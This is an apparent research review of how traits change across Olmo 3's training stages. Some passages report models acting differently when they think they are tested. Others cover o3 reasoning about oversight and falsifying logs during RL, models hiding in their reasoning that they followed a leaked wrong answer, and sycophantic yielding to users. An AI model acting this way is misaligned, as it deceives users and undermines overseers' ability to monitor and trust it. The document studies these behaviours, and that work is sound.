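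An average rise of 1.5 times over nearly the whole RLVR stage looks too small to include the near doubling between Olmo 3 and 3.1. But Aranguri and Bloom used more benchmarks, and the rate varies a lot between benchmarks. The June comparison also starts at step 50, so it leaves out any rise in the first 50 steps after DPO.

The individual points are less precise than 3,552 independent rollouts would make them, because eight answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. The researchers estimate an effective sample size of about 200 for each benchmark and checkpoint, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5.5 percentage points either way at a true rate of 20%.

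### Which of these changes hold up on other prompts

Two other groups have since measured the same stages. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) tested the 32B model after SFT, after DPO and as Olmo 3.1, using 440 prompts from SorryBench and 313 from StrongREJECT, two more collections of harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say things they don't believe.

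| Measured by | Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The June researchers | 32B | About 1% in pretraining, about 15% when finished | High | Sharply lower | Higher again |
| Feng and colleagues | 32B | Not tested | Similar to DPO | Similar to SFT | Substantially higher |
| Heidari and colleagues | 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Heidari and colleagues | 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

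All three groups found that evaluation awareness rose during RLVR in the 32B model. The evidence for a drop after DPO is much weaker. Neither of the later groups saw one in the 32B model, and the type of prompt doesn't obviously explain the disagreement, because Feng and colleagues also used harmful requests. Heidari and colleagues found a drop in the 7B model, but only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

The levels in the table can't be compared between groups. Heidari and colleagues told their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, and almost all the remarks it found were still "weak or ambiguous". They also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, while Olmo 3's reasoning often runs to thousands, so they would have missed any remark that came after that point. Feng and colleagues let their models write up to 16,384 tokens and found rates between 12.6% and 51.8% in their main experiments, which also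 included QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba.

All three groups agree that RLVR raises the rate, but they tested checkpoints from the same 32B training run. Their results are good evidence about that run but weak evidence about what another random seed would produce. The 7B model is a separate run, and its rise from 2.5% to 3.2% is small enough to be noise.

#### What changed inside the model

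More remarks could mean that the model recognises tests more often, or only that it mentions them more readily. Heidari and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities with a probe, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates two kinds of input. They built it from 16 pairs of short prompts, for example telling the model that it is talking to a real user in one prompt and to an AI evaluator in the other. They then checked whether the direction also separated MASK prompts from ordinary user requests.

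It did so to some extent even in the base models, and better after SFT. The direction hardly changed after that, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints (1 means identical). Yet the 32B model remarked on being tested more often in the last stage. This is consistent with the model mentioning tests more readily without having become much better at recognising them.

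The probe barely predicted which individual prompts would draw a remark, though, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer. Pushing the activations towards the evaluation side made the remarks more common, so the probe's direction has some influence on what the model writes. The effect was small in the 32B Think model, at most about 0.2 points on the judge's scale of 0 to 3.

Feng and colleagues instead ranked individual neurons by how much their activity in sentences that mention a test differed from their activity in the rest of the same reasoning. The number of strongly selective neurons grew from SFT to RLVR. Holding the top 5,000 neurons, out of about 1.8 million, at their usual average activity cut the remark to at most 1.4% of rollouts in every model, while doing the same to random neurons changed little. The growth in selective neurons describes how the trained model produces the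 remark but, as Feng and colleagues point out, doesn't show that RLVR raised the rate through those neurons.

### Does the remark make the model refuse?

The refusal gap that Aranguri and Bloom reported could arise even if a model's saying it is being tested had no effect on whether it refuses. Blatantly harmful prompts are more likely to lead a model to say this, and models mostly refuse those prompts anyway.

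Suppose a model answers two prompts eight times each. It refuses the first every time and mentions a test in four of those answers. It refuses the second twice and never mentions a test. All four answers that mention a test are refusals, compared with six of the twelve that don't. The refusal rate is therefore 50 percentage points higher when the model mentions a test, although mentioning it made no difference on either prompt.

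The June researchers therefore compared answers to the same prompt. They used Fortress questions for which some rollouts mentioned a test and others didn't, and calculated the difference in refusal rates between the two groups at each SFT and RLVR checkpoint. The difference showed no clear trend during SFT. It tended to grow during RLVR, but varied widely from one checkpoint to the next.

Some of that noise was unavoidable, because the model mentions being tested least often on Fortress. If 5% of the benchmark's 800 rollouts mentioned a test, that would be only 40 rollouts, and most would be the only one for their question that did. A refusal rate based on 40 rollouts has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, about as large as the effect the researchers were looking for. Many more samples per question would help, and outsiders can generate them because the checkpoints are public.

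Comparing rollouts from the same prompt doesn't establish what causes what either. In one rollout the model may dwell on the risks of a request, which could lead it both to mention a test and to refuse.

Feng and colleagues tested for this kind of shared cause in QwQ-32B, one of the models that wrote reasoning for Olmo 3's SFT data. On questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test, suppressing the 30,000 most selective neurons lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while suppressing random neurons lowered them only to 54.5%. Since the model hadn't mentioned a test even before the neurons were suppressed, the loss of such remarks can't explain the drop.

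They then estimated that losing the text of the remark accounted for 4% to 10% of the total fall in refusals, depending on the number of neurons, with margins of error that included zero. About half of the fall came from the same neurons' direct contribution to an internal direction associated with refusing. So in QwQ-32B, some of the neurons behind the remark also support refusal, and a model could show a gap between rollouts with and without the remark even if the words had very little effect.

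Other researchers inserted statements of evaluation awareness into the reasoning of eight open-weight models, or deleted existing statements, and let the models continue. The answers shifted only slightly. The experiment did not compare Olmo 3's checkpoints, so such statements might still have gained some influence on its answers during the RLVR stage, as the noisy Fortress comparison hints.

#### Different remarks under one label

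The judge's definition is broad. In the June study, the judge counted the passage "Maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", which could mean that a developer is running a safety test or that an ordinary user is trying to get around the model's rules. A model can reasonably notice the second in real use, and refusing because of it wouldn't make a test misleading. A commenter on the study raised this point and doubted that anyone could reliably tell the two meanings apart.

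The wording of these remarks also matters for what the model does next. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates remarks about a test of capability, such as whether the model can follow instructions, from remarks about a test of safety. According to its abstract, Qwen3-32B complied with Fortress prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often after a capability remark than after a safety remark. A training stage could therefore change how often the model refuses without changing the total rate of remarks, by replacing one kind with the other. Nobody has yet published a breakdown by kind of remark for Olmo 3's stages.

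### Looking for the source in the training data

The June researchers searched the public SFT and DPO data to see whether the model had learned the remark there. They found 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both datasets and ran the same judge on the answers.

| Answer | Written by | Share that mention a test |
|---|---|---|
| SFT example | DeepSeek-R1 | 21% |
| DPO, chosen | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
| DPO, rejected | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

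A fifth of the examples on these prompts mention a test (first row), which explains much of the high rate after SFT.

The researchers explained the drop after DPO in a similar way. Only 8% of the chosen answers mention a test, compared with 21% in SFT, so the model was learning from many good answers without the remark. More SFT on the chosen answers would indeed pull the model's rate towards 8%. But DPO learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen ones contain the remark five times as often as the rejected ones. A commenter objected that DPO should therefore have raised the rate, and a simple model supports this.

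#### What DPO should do to a yes/no trait

Suppose we track only whether each answer mentions a test. Let $a$ be the share of chosen answers that mention one and $b$ the share of rejected answers that do, and assume that mentions in chosen and rejected answers are independent. Let $p$ be the probability that the model in training mentions a test, and $q$ the same probability for the frozen reference model.

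The DPO loss compares two log-ratios. An answer with the trait has the log-ratio $\ln(p/q)$, and one without it has $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$. If both answers in a pair have the trait, or neither does, the log-ratios cancel and the pair has no effect on $p$. That leaves the pairs in which exactly one answer has it. Define

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right],$$

which is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of the trait. When only the chosen answer has the trait, which happens in a share $a(1-b)$ of pairs, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(\Delta)$. When only the rejected answer has it, in a share $b(1-a)$, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$. The average loss is therefore

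$$L(\Delta) = -a(1-b)\ln\sigma(\Delta) - b(1-a)\ln\sigma(-\Delta) + \text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(\Delta) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b)+b(1-a)},$$

and solving for the change in log-odds gives

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{a(1-b)}{b(1-a)}.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. With $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.016$, about 79 pairs in 1,000 have the remark only in the chosen answer and about 15 only in the rejected one. The natural logarithm of their ratio is 1.68. If $\beta$ were 1, a model that started at 21% would end at about 59%, and a smaller $\beta$ would make the final rate higher.

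Real training stops well short of this minimum, but $\Delta$ moves toward it from the start, because the slope of the loss at $\Delta = 0$ is $-(a-b)/2$. The reference rate $q$ doesn't affect the size or sign of the shift, so in this model it doesn't matter that the SFT answers contained the remark more often than the chosen answers did.

#### Why the rate might have fallen anyway

The simple model leaves out a lot, and several of the omissions could reverse the result.

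One is that DPO acts on whole answers. The chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in quality, style and much else, and the remark may accompany some habit that DPO discouraged. For instance, if R1's examples had taught the model to put off addressing a request and speculate about the user's motives, and DPO favoured more direct reasoning, the remark could have become rarer as a side effect.

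With a single yes/no trait, any probability that leaves one kind of answer must go to the other. In a language model, the chosen and rejected answers can both become less likely as the DPO loss falls, because probability can move to answers in neither set. If those answers seldom mention a test, the model mentions tests less often, even though the chosen answers do so more often than the rejected ones.

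Differences between prompts could matter too. The 21%, 8% and 1.6% are averages over prompts that the two datasets share, but DPO training also used many others. A model might learn to make the remark on some kinds of prompt and drop it on others, and the five test benchmarks might contain more of the kinds where it drops it.

The datasets may also be the wrong ones. The researchers used the 7B model's Dolci Think sets to explain 32B checkpoints. The shares in the separate 32B sets could be different, and checking them requires no training. The mismatch probably isn't the full answer, because Heidari and colleagues found that it was the 7B model whose rate fell after DPO, and Ai2 made this data for that model.

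Alternatively, there may be little to explain in the 32B model, because only one of three sets of measurements showed the drop. In the other two, the rate stayed about level from SFT to DPO. A level rate also conflicts with the simple model, which predicts a rise, but a small increase offset by other effects is easier to believe than a sharp reversal. The most useful next step is probably to run all three groups' prompts and judges on the same two checkpoints.

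### The rise during RLVR, in Olmo 3 and in o3

The same search isn't possible for RLVR, where the most dependable change took place, because the rollouts aren't public. Outside researchers therefore can't count how often the remark appeared in rewarded and unrewarded answers.

The remaining explanations are hypotheses. GRPO could have spread the remark just because it appeared slightly more often in high-scoring answers. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learns to anticipate what an evaluator will reward, and that evaluation awareness is a by-product. A reader of the June study guessed, more specifically, that if a verifier accepts only some of the valid answers, a model gains by working out which format the grader accepts.

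Evidence from a closed model gives some support to the idea that RL encourages models to think about graders. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined part of the RL training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This part trained capabilities and came before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI, so they had access to checkpoints that outsiders don't have.

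On alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of rollouts in which o3 said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. o3's rise was much steeper than Olmo 3's, but the two models were given different tests and had different starting points. Olmo 3 had learned to say it was being tested before its RL began.

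Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked a wider category they call metagaming, or reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's scenario. A model that avoids a forbidden shortcut because a monitor might catch it is metagaming, even if it doesn't think it is being tested. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests.

In their test where the model can falsify a log, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't mentioning oversight more often just because it was writing more. The same comparison would be worth making for Olmo 3, where anyone can measure the length of the reasoning at each RLVR checkpoint.

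In another test, they told the model that scoring above some threshold would block its deployment, and in a second version that scoring below it would. Awareness of the evaluation rose during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. The June study's prompts don't vary the incentive in this way, so it is unclear whether Olmo 3's remarks about being tested depend on it.

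Behaviour didn't reliably get better or worse as metagaming increased. In a test where o3 could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

The later stages of o3's training also show why a falling rate is hard to interpret. Between the end of this RL phase and deployment, metagaming in the log test dropped from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for better reasons, or it may have stopped stating its reasoning about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which. A drop in Olmo 3's remarks about being tested after DPO would be ambiguous in the same way, but outsiders could investigate it themselves because they have the weights from before and after that stage.

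## Sycophancy, concealed hints and harmfulness representations, stage by stage

Researchers have used the same public weights to find when several other traits appear during training, without training any models themselves. Sycophancy is the most studied of these traits. A sycophantic model agrees with the user, or backs down when the user objects, even if the user gives no reason. Studies of open checkpoints have placed the origin of sycophancy at almost every training stage, although it is usually attributed to preference training, since people and reward models often favour answers that agree with the user.

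### How much a model yields

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 checkpoints, 197 of them from Olmo 3 at 7B and 32B, across 30 model lineages. They gave each model a short first-person story, such as one whose narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and asked whether the action was wrong or acceptable. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint had the same verdict to defend, and ran each story once with each verdict.

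The user then replied and asked for a second verdict. The reply stated the opposite opinion, challenged the verdict without naming another ("Are you sure?"), or made a neutral remark. Capitulation is the extra chance that the model abandons the planted verdict under pressure:

$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\big].$$

Here $r$ is the planted verdict, and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from it. Suppose that when the planted verdict is "wrong", a model flips 20% of the time after the neutral remark and 80% after the opposing opinion, and that when it is "acceptable", the model flips 30% and 70% of the time. Then $S_{\text{op}}$ is the average of the two differences, 0.6 and 0.4, which is 0.5.

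At the end of the first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B flipped its verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark, so its verdicts were barely stable. Without this control, the instability would have looked like sycophancy.

Deference measures how far the second verdict follows the user's opinion, whichever verdict the researchers planted:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{4}\big[P(W,W) + P(A,W) - P(W,A) - P(A,A)\big].$$

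$P$ is the probability that the model answers "wrong". The first letter in the brackets is the planted verdict and the second is the user's opinion ($W$ for wrong, $A$ for acceptable). A model that always repeats the user's opinion scores 0.5. The finished Olmo 3 7B base model scores 0.42 and has an $S_{\text{op}}$ of 0.54, so it was already very sycophantic before post-training.

Most of that happened in the first 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 added instruction data to the mix. $S_{\text{op}}$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 and deference from 0.21 to 0.43. Deference in a single message, where the model had no earlier verdict to defend, hardly changed. The model also changed its verdict less often after the neutral remark, so it was learning to keep its verdict in general but give it up when a user disagreed.

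Post-training then changed $S_{\text{op}}$ by about 0.15 or less, lowering it in the 7B Instruct branch and raising it in the Think branch. But even the direction depends on the questions. On a second set of 240 items asking whether factual claims were true, $S_{\text{op}}$ rose in both 7B branches, from 0.39 to 0.50 for Instruct and to 0.68 for Think. In the 32B model, it fell slightly in both branches. There is no common direction when the other lineages are included in the average.

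### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield to opposing opinions equally often on average but on different questions. Hermes 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same base model. On the peanut story, the opposing opinion raised the chance of a flip from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's model.

Huang and Cai call the list of pressure effects across all 240 questions an item map, and asked which earlier checkpoint best predicts a final model's map. Some questions draw flips even without pressure, so they first predicted the final map from the earlier checkpoint's unpressured answers alone. They then added that checkpoint's own map and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared:

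$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}(\text{unpressured answers} + \text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{unpressured answers})}.$$

SSE is the sum of squared prediction errors on questions left out of the fitting. If adding the map lowers SSE from 100 to 15, $I$ is 0.85. The next table gives $I$ for the stated-opinion map on the moral stories. The sibling is a model trained from the same base by another route. An Olmo 3 Think model's sibling is the Instruct model, and vice versa.

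| Final model | Base | Own SFT | Own DPO | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

You can predict almost nothing about where a model will yield from where its base model does, even though the Olmo 3 base models already yield a lot. Huang and Cai say that SFT sets part of the pattern and DPO sets most of it, but in Olmo 3 this is true only of the Instruct models. In the Think models, the pattern was nearly complete after SFT, and DPO added almost nothing. This may be because the Instruct branch's preference data includes multi-turn conversations, which resemble the test, but nobody has checked.

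RLVR usually changes the map little, although it produced most of the map in OLMo 2 32B. RL without SFT can leave the base model's pattern largely intact. On a related measure that pools 13 user messages, the base model predicts 0.94 of the map for Olmo 3 RL-Zero's mathematics model, but 0.33 for the instruction-following model. These figures fall to 0.76 and 0.05 with the chat template, so they depend a lot on the conversation's format.

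The maps could help auditors with limited time. For Tülu 3 70B, the top fifth of questions by pressure effect overlapped 90% between the DPO checkpoint and the final model. A sibling model's top fifth overlapped 50% with the final model's, and chance would give 20%.

Huang and Cai warn that they can tell when yielding changed but not which part of training changed it. Their error margins cover variation between questions but not between training runs. They also read the Think models' verdicts without letting them reason first, so the results may not reflect how those models behave in normal use.

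### Why sycophancy studies blame different stages

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy is in place before preference training. They ran three benchmarks on the stage checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. These are the Olmo 3 scores, where a higher percentage means more sycophancy:

| Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
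|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: drops a correct answer when the user disputes it | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Perez: sides with the user's stated opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT: flatters or shields the user when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

Across the three models, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was always at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Three of those four increases were in Olmo 3 (the three rows above), where DPO raised sycophancy every time. The largest increase after SFT came from RLVR, which added 11.7 points on the opinion benchmark.

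A high score after SFT also doesn't show that DPO is harmless. SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time after SFT, so preference training could add at most 8.2 points. The same preference data might have raised a less sycophantic model's score much more.

Yang and colleagues also estimated how strongly each training example activates an internal direction linked to sycophancy. SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but SFT used many more examples, so they concluded that SFT exposed the models to the trait more. DPO could still have strengthened the trait, because it learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers, and the chosen answers scored higher in all three model families.

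Another group measured the same branch and attributed the rise in sycophancy to DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B Instruct's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubles at that stage.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring how often answers change. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, point out that this rate depends on both how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how firmly the model held its original answer. They measure firmness as the gap between the log-probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. The influence, or push, is the amount by which the user's claim shrinks that gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

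Suppose a base model prefers its own answer to the user's by a margin of 1, and the user's claim shifts that margin by 2 toward the user's answer, so the model switches. After post-training, the margin is 5 and the same claim shifts it by 3, so the model keeps its answer. Counting changed answers would make the model look less sycophantic after post-training, even though the user's claim now moves it more.

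Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including OLMo 2 7B and Tülu 3 8B at every stage. Every base model already deferred to a claim placed before the question, and more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The base models mostly did not drop an answer after a bare objection, but every post-trained checkpoint did.

That seems to contradict Huang and Cai, who found that most base models capitulated. But Yao and colleagues let the model give its own answer, whereas Huang and Cai inserted verdicts that the model might never have given, and a model should abandon those more readily.

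### When the reasoning hides a hint

A model can also follow a hint without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so someone monitoring that reasoning would see what looks like an independent derivation. Arav Dhoot tested this on the base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints of Olmo 3. He used 100 multiple-choice questions that the base model could answer correctly at least twice in four tries, and sampled 20 answers to each question from every checkpoint. Each prompt contained a block of metadata with a wrong answer, as if an answer key had leaked.

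A language model judged whether each rollout gave the planted answer and, if so, whether the reasoning concealed the hint's influence.

| Checkpoint | How often it followed the hint | Concealment when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Base | About 10% | Highest of the four, mostly because of formatting |
| SFT | Nearly double the base rate, the highest | 43%, the lowest |
| DPO | Slightly lower than SFT | Above 50% |
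| RLVR | The lowest | About the same as DPO |

The base model's concealment mostly reflects poorly formed responses rather than an attempt to hide the metadata. In 85% of the cases counted as concealment, it rambled or repeated the question at length without mentioning the metadata. In most of the others, it answered before giving any reasoning or gave none at all.

After SFT, in about half of the transcripts, the model worked out the correct answer, pointed out that it didn't match the answer in the metadata, and went with the metadata anyway. After DPO, it more often changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or redefined a term until the planted answer seemed to follow. After RLVR, it tended to cite other parts of the metadata, such as the listed success rate, instead of the planted answer.

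The rise in concealment at DPO could partly reflect a drop in the number of rollouts that follow the hint. Concealment is measured as a share of those rollouts, so it can rise without any new concealment. Suppose 200 of 1,000 rollouts follow the hint after SFT and 86 of them conceal it, which is 43%. If DPO teaches the model to resist the hint in 30 of the 114 rollouts that followed it openly, 170 rollouts follow it and 86 still conceal it, which is 51%. The altered calculations in the transcripts suggest that this isn't the full explanation, but counting concealed cases as a share of all rollouts would show how much concealment itself increased.

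Dhoot's description of the follow rates also seems inconsistent. He calls the declines at DPO and RLVR marginal, but a rate of almost 20% would have to fall by half to end below the base model's.

Dhoot also tested the models without letting them reason before answering. Written reasoning reduced what he calls unfaithful behaviour, which apparently means following the hint, by 8 points in the base model, 11 after SFT and 13 after RLVR. After DPO, reasoning increased it by 2 points, which was not statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence that reasoning stopped helping after DPO, but not that it made the model worse.

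A smaller test on 60 harder science questions gave a similar trajectory with wider error margins. Dhoot presents the work as a case study of one model family and one kind of hint, and says other recipes might give entirely different results.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different measure of honesty in explanations, testing how much a model's explanation of its answer helps someone predict its behaviour. By contrast, this score generally rose through Olmo 3's post-training and was highest in the longest-trained 32B Think model, but it dropped when Ai2 trained the Instruct branch on its SFT data. The two results are compatible because an explanation can help predict a model's usual behaviour and still leave out the one hint that decided a particular answer.

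### How harmfulness directions develop

Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace tracked how Olmo 3 7B represents harmful requests internally, rather than how it responds to them, across 39 checkpoints from the start of pretraining to the final Instruct model.

For each checkpoint, they ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model and recorded its activations at layer 15. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

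$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(x_i^{\text{harmful}}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a(x_j^{\text{harmless}}).$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation vector for prompt $x$, and $v$ is the harmfulness direction. One direction was computed for each of seven kinds of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, from 1,000 prompts each, and another for harm in general.

#### The classifier test

If the direction captures harmfulness, the product $a(x) \cdot v$ should be larger for harmful prompts. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

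The score was very high at step 0, before the model had learned anything. A randomly initialised network still turns different words into different activations, so the average activation for prompts about weapons differs from the average for prompts about recipes. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model paraphrase the test prompts, early scores fell for some kinds of harm but stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy. The untrained model scored near chance, and later checkpoints improved roughly as expected, only when they used harmless prompts with the same structure as the harmful ones.

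In any trajectory study that uses a probe, an AUROC of 0.9 at the first checkpoint might suggest that a concept appears early in pretraining, even if the probe is only picking up vocabulary. Running the same probe on the untrained model takes little compute and can help distinguish the two.

#### The steering test

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answers:

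$$a \leftarrow a + \alpha v.$$

Maruyama and Pace took directions from six checkpoints, added them to or subtracted them from the final Instruct model's activations, and counted refusals. The unmodified model refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced incoherent text or had no reliable effect. Adding directions from around step 100,000 of pretraining onward raised refusals predictably. Directions from post-trained checkpoints worked much better, and adding even a small multiple of one could increase refusals sharply. Subtracting the direction reduced refusals only modestly, which suggests that refusals also depend on other factors.

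Poor steering by an early direction doesn't prove that the early model lacked a concept of harm. All the directions were tested in the final model, which may represent the same concept in different coordinates. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether the later shifts are mostly such a change of coordinates.

#### When the directions become stable

When the harmfulness representations stabilized depends on the measure. The similarity between each kind of harm and harm in general settled within the first few thousand steps, while the relations among the seven kinds changed little after step 100,000. The seven kinds never merged into one direction, and privacy remained the clearest outlier.

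The general direction changed during training, and checkpoints within a phase had more similar directions than checkpoints from different phases. The largest shift came between the base model and SFT, and it persisted through DPO and the final model. Maruyama and Pace note that they had no checkpoints between base and SFT, so the shift could have been gradual.

Refusal seems to depend even more on post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the direction that controls refusal in the aligned model with its closest precursor in 13 late base-model checkpoints. The cosine similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155, so the two were almost at right angles. The precursor was stabilizing over those checkpoints but not moving towards the later refusal direction. This makes it unlikely that the refusal direction develops gradually late in base-model training.

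In Olmo 3, removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero, while the model's moral judgments stayed about as accurate as before. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found a working refusal direction in an OLMo model by the end of SFT. The direction had a stronger effect from DPO onwards, but the paper cautions that comparing stages doesn't isolate the cause.

### Risky choices: a split at SFT?

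Some traits differ between the Think and Instruct branches. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, asked models to choose between gambles, such as an 80% chance of winning 5,000 or a certain 3,500. They stated the odds directly or showed a history of past payoffs. They then fitted a standard model of human choice in which the probability of choosing option A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))}},$$

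where $u$ is the fitted value of an option. A large $\beta$ means that the model almost always takes the option it values more, and a $\beta$ near 0 means that it chooses at random. The fit capped $\beta$ at 1,000. The table gives $\beta$ for gains in the 7B models.

| Branch and format | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, stated odds | 309 | 320 | 215 |
| Think, stated odds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
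| Instruct, payoff histories | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Think, payoff histories | 21.7 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When the odds are stated, the branches already differ after SFT and change little afterwards. Ge and colleagues therefore hypothesize that SFT is the main source of the split. The results with payoff histories fit this hypothesis less well, because the larger change came later, when the Think model's $\beta$ jumped from 21.7 to the cap at DPO. All the choices derive from three basic pairs of gambles, and Ge and colleagues advise caution about the exact parameter values.

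### What stage checkpoints can support

| Study | Trait | Stage with the main change | Evidence within that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Cai | How much Olmo 3 7B yields | Mid-training | Step checkpoints |
| Huang and Cai | Which questions Olmo 3 yields on | SFT for Think, DPO for Instruct | Step checkpoints for Think SFT |
| Yang and colleagues | Sycophancy on three benchmarks | Pretraining and SFT | None for SFT |
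| Yao and colleagues | Giving up an answer after an objection | Post-training as a whole | None |
| Dhoot | Concealing a hint | DPO | None |
| Maruyama and Pace | Harmfulness direction | SFT | None |
| Ge and colleagues | Consistency in risky choices | SFT, as a hypothesis | None |

Stage checkpoints can show which stage a change occurred in, but not when within that stage, and the timing matters in Olmo 3's mid-training. With only the finished base model, Huang and Cai would have found an $S_{\text{op}}$ of 0.54 and might have concluded that the model learned to yield from ordinary web text. The step checkpoints show that most of the rise occurred within 2,000 steps, just after instruction data entered the mix. Yang and colleagues attribute part of Olmo 3's sycophancy to "pretraining" based on the finished base model, so their result can't separate the effect of web text from that of the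 instruction data.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) explains that Ai2 started the Instruct branch's SFT from the Think branch's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. A comparison of the base model with the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of SFT on different data, and the large shift in the harmfulness direction could come from either round. The Think SFT checkpoint is public, so adding it to the comparison would require only one more measurement.

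It also changes how to read the risky-choice result. The Instruct model's weights came from a model that already had the Think model's consistency with stated odds, so the Instruct model apparently lost that consistency in the second round of SFT rather than never learning it.

Small differences between stages could also come from variation between nearby checkpoints, like that in the evaluation-awareness study. Testing more questions doesn't remove this variation, because the checkpoints themselves behave differently. If sycophancy typically varies by 4 points among the last few SFT checkpoints, the 3.3-point increase on SycEval after DPO is weak evidence that DPO makes the model more sycophantic. Researchers can measure this variation for SFT and RLVR in Olmo 3's Think models, where step checkpoints are public.

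DPO is harder to study because each model has only one DPO checkpoint. The rise in concealment that Dhoot reports and the Instruct models' pattern of yielding both point to DPO, but checking whether another run would repeat them requires retraining that stage on the public preference data.

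## Tracing a behaviour to preference data

Retraining a DPO stage takes more work than testing a checkpoint, so it helps to know first which of the public preference pairs to change. If the pairs favour a change seen in the model, that is only a correlation. Showing that they caused the change requires altering them, repeating the training and measuring the model again.

### How Olmo 3's values changed between stages

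*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, measures which values Olmo 3 7B Instruct favours when a request has no single right answer. A fuller write-up, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes the test, which has 43,960 queries. Each query is an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" or "luxury". Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample answers per query, ranging from strongly opposing each value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A language model then placed Olmo's answer on both scales, and the value with the higher position counted as the one Olmo favoured.

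The researchers converted these wins into one score $s$ per value with a Bradley-Terry model, in which value $i$ beats value $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

A value that scores 1 point higher than another wins about 73% of the time.

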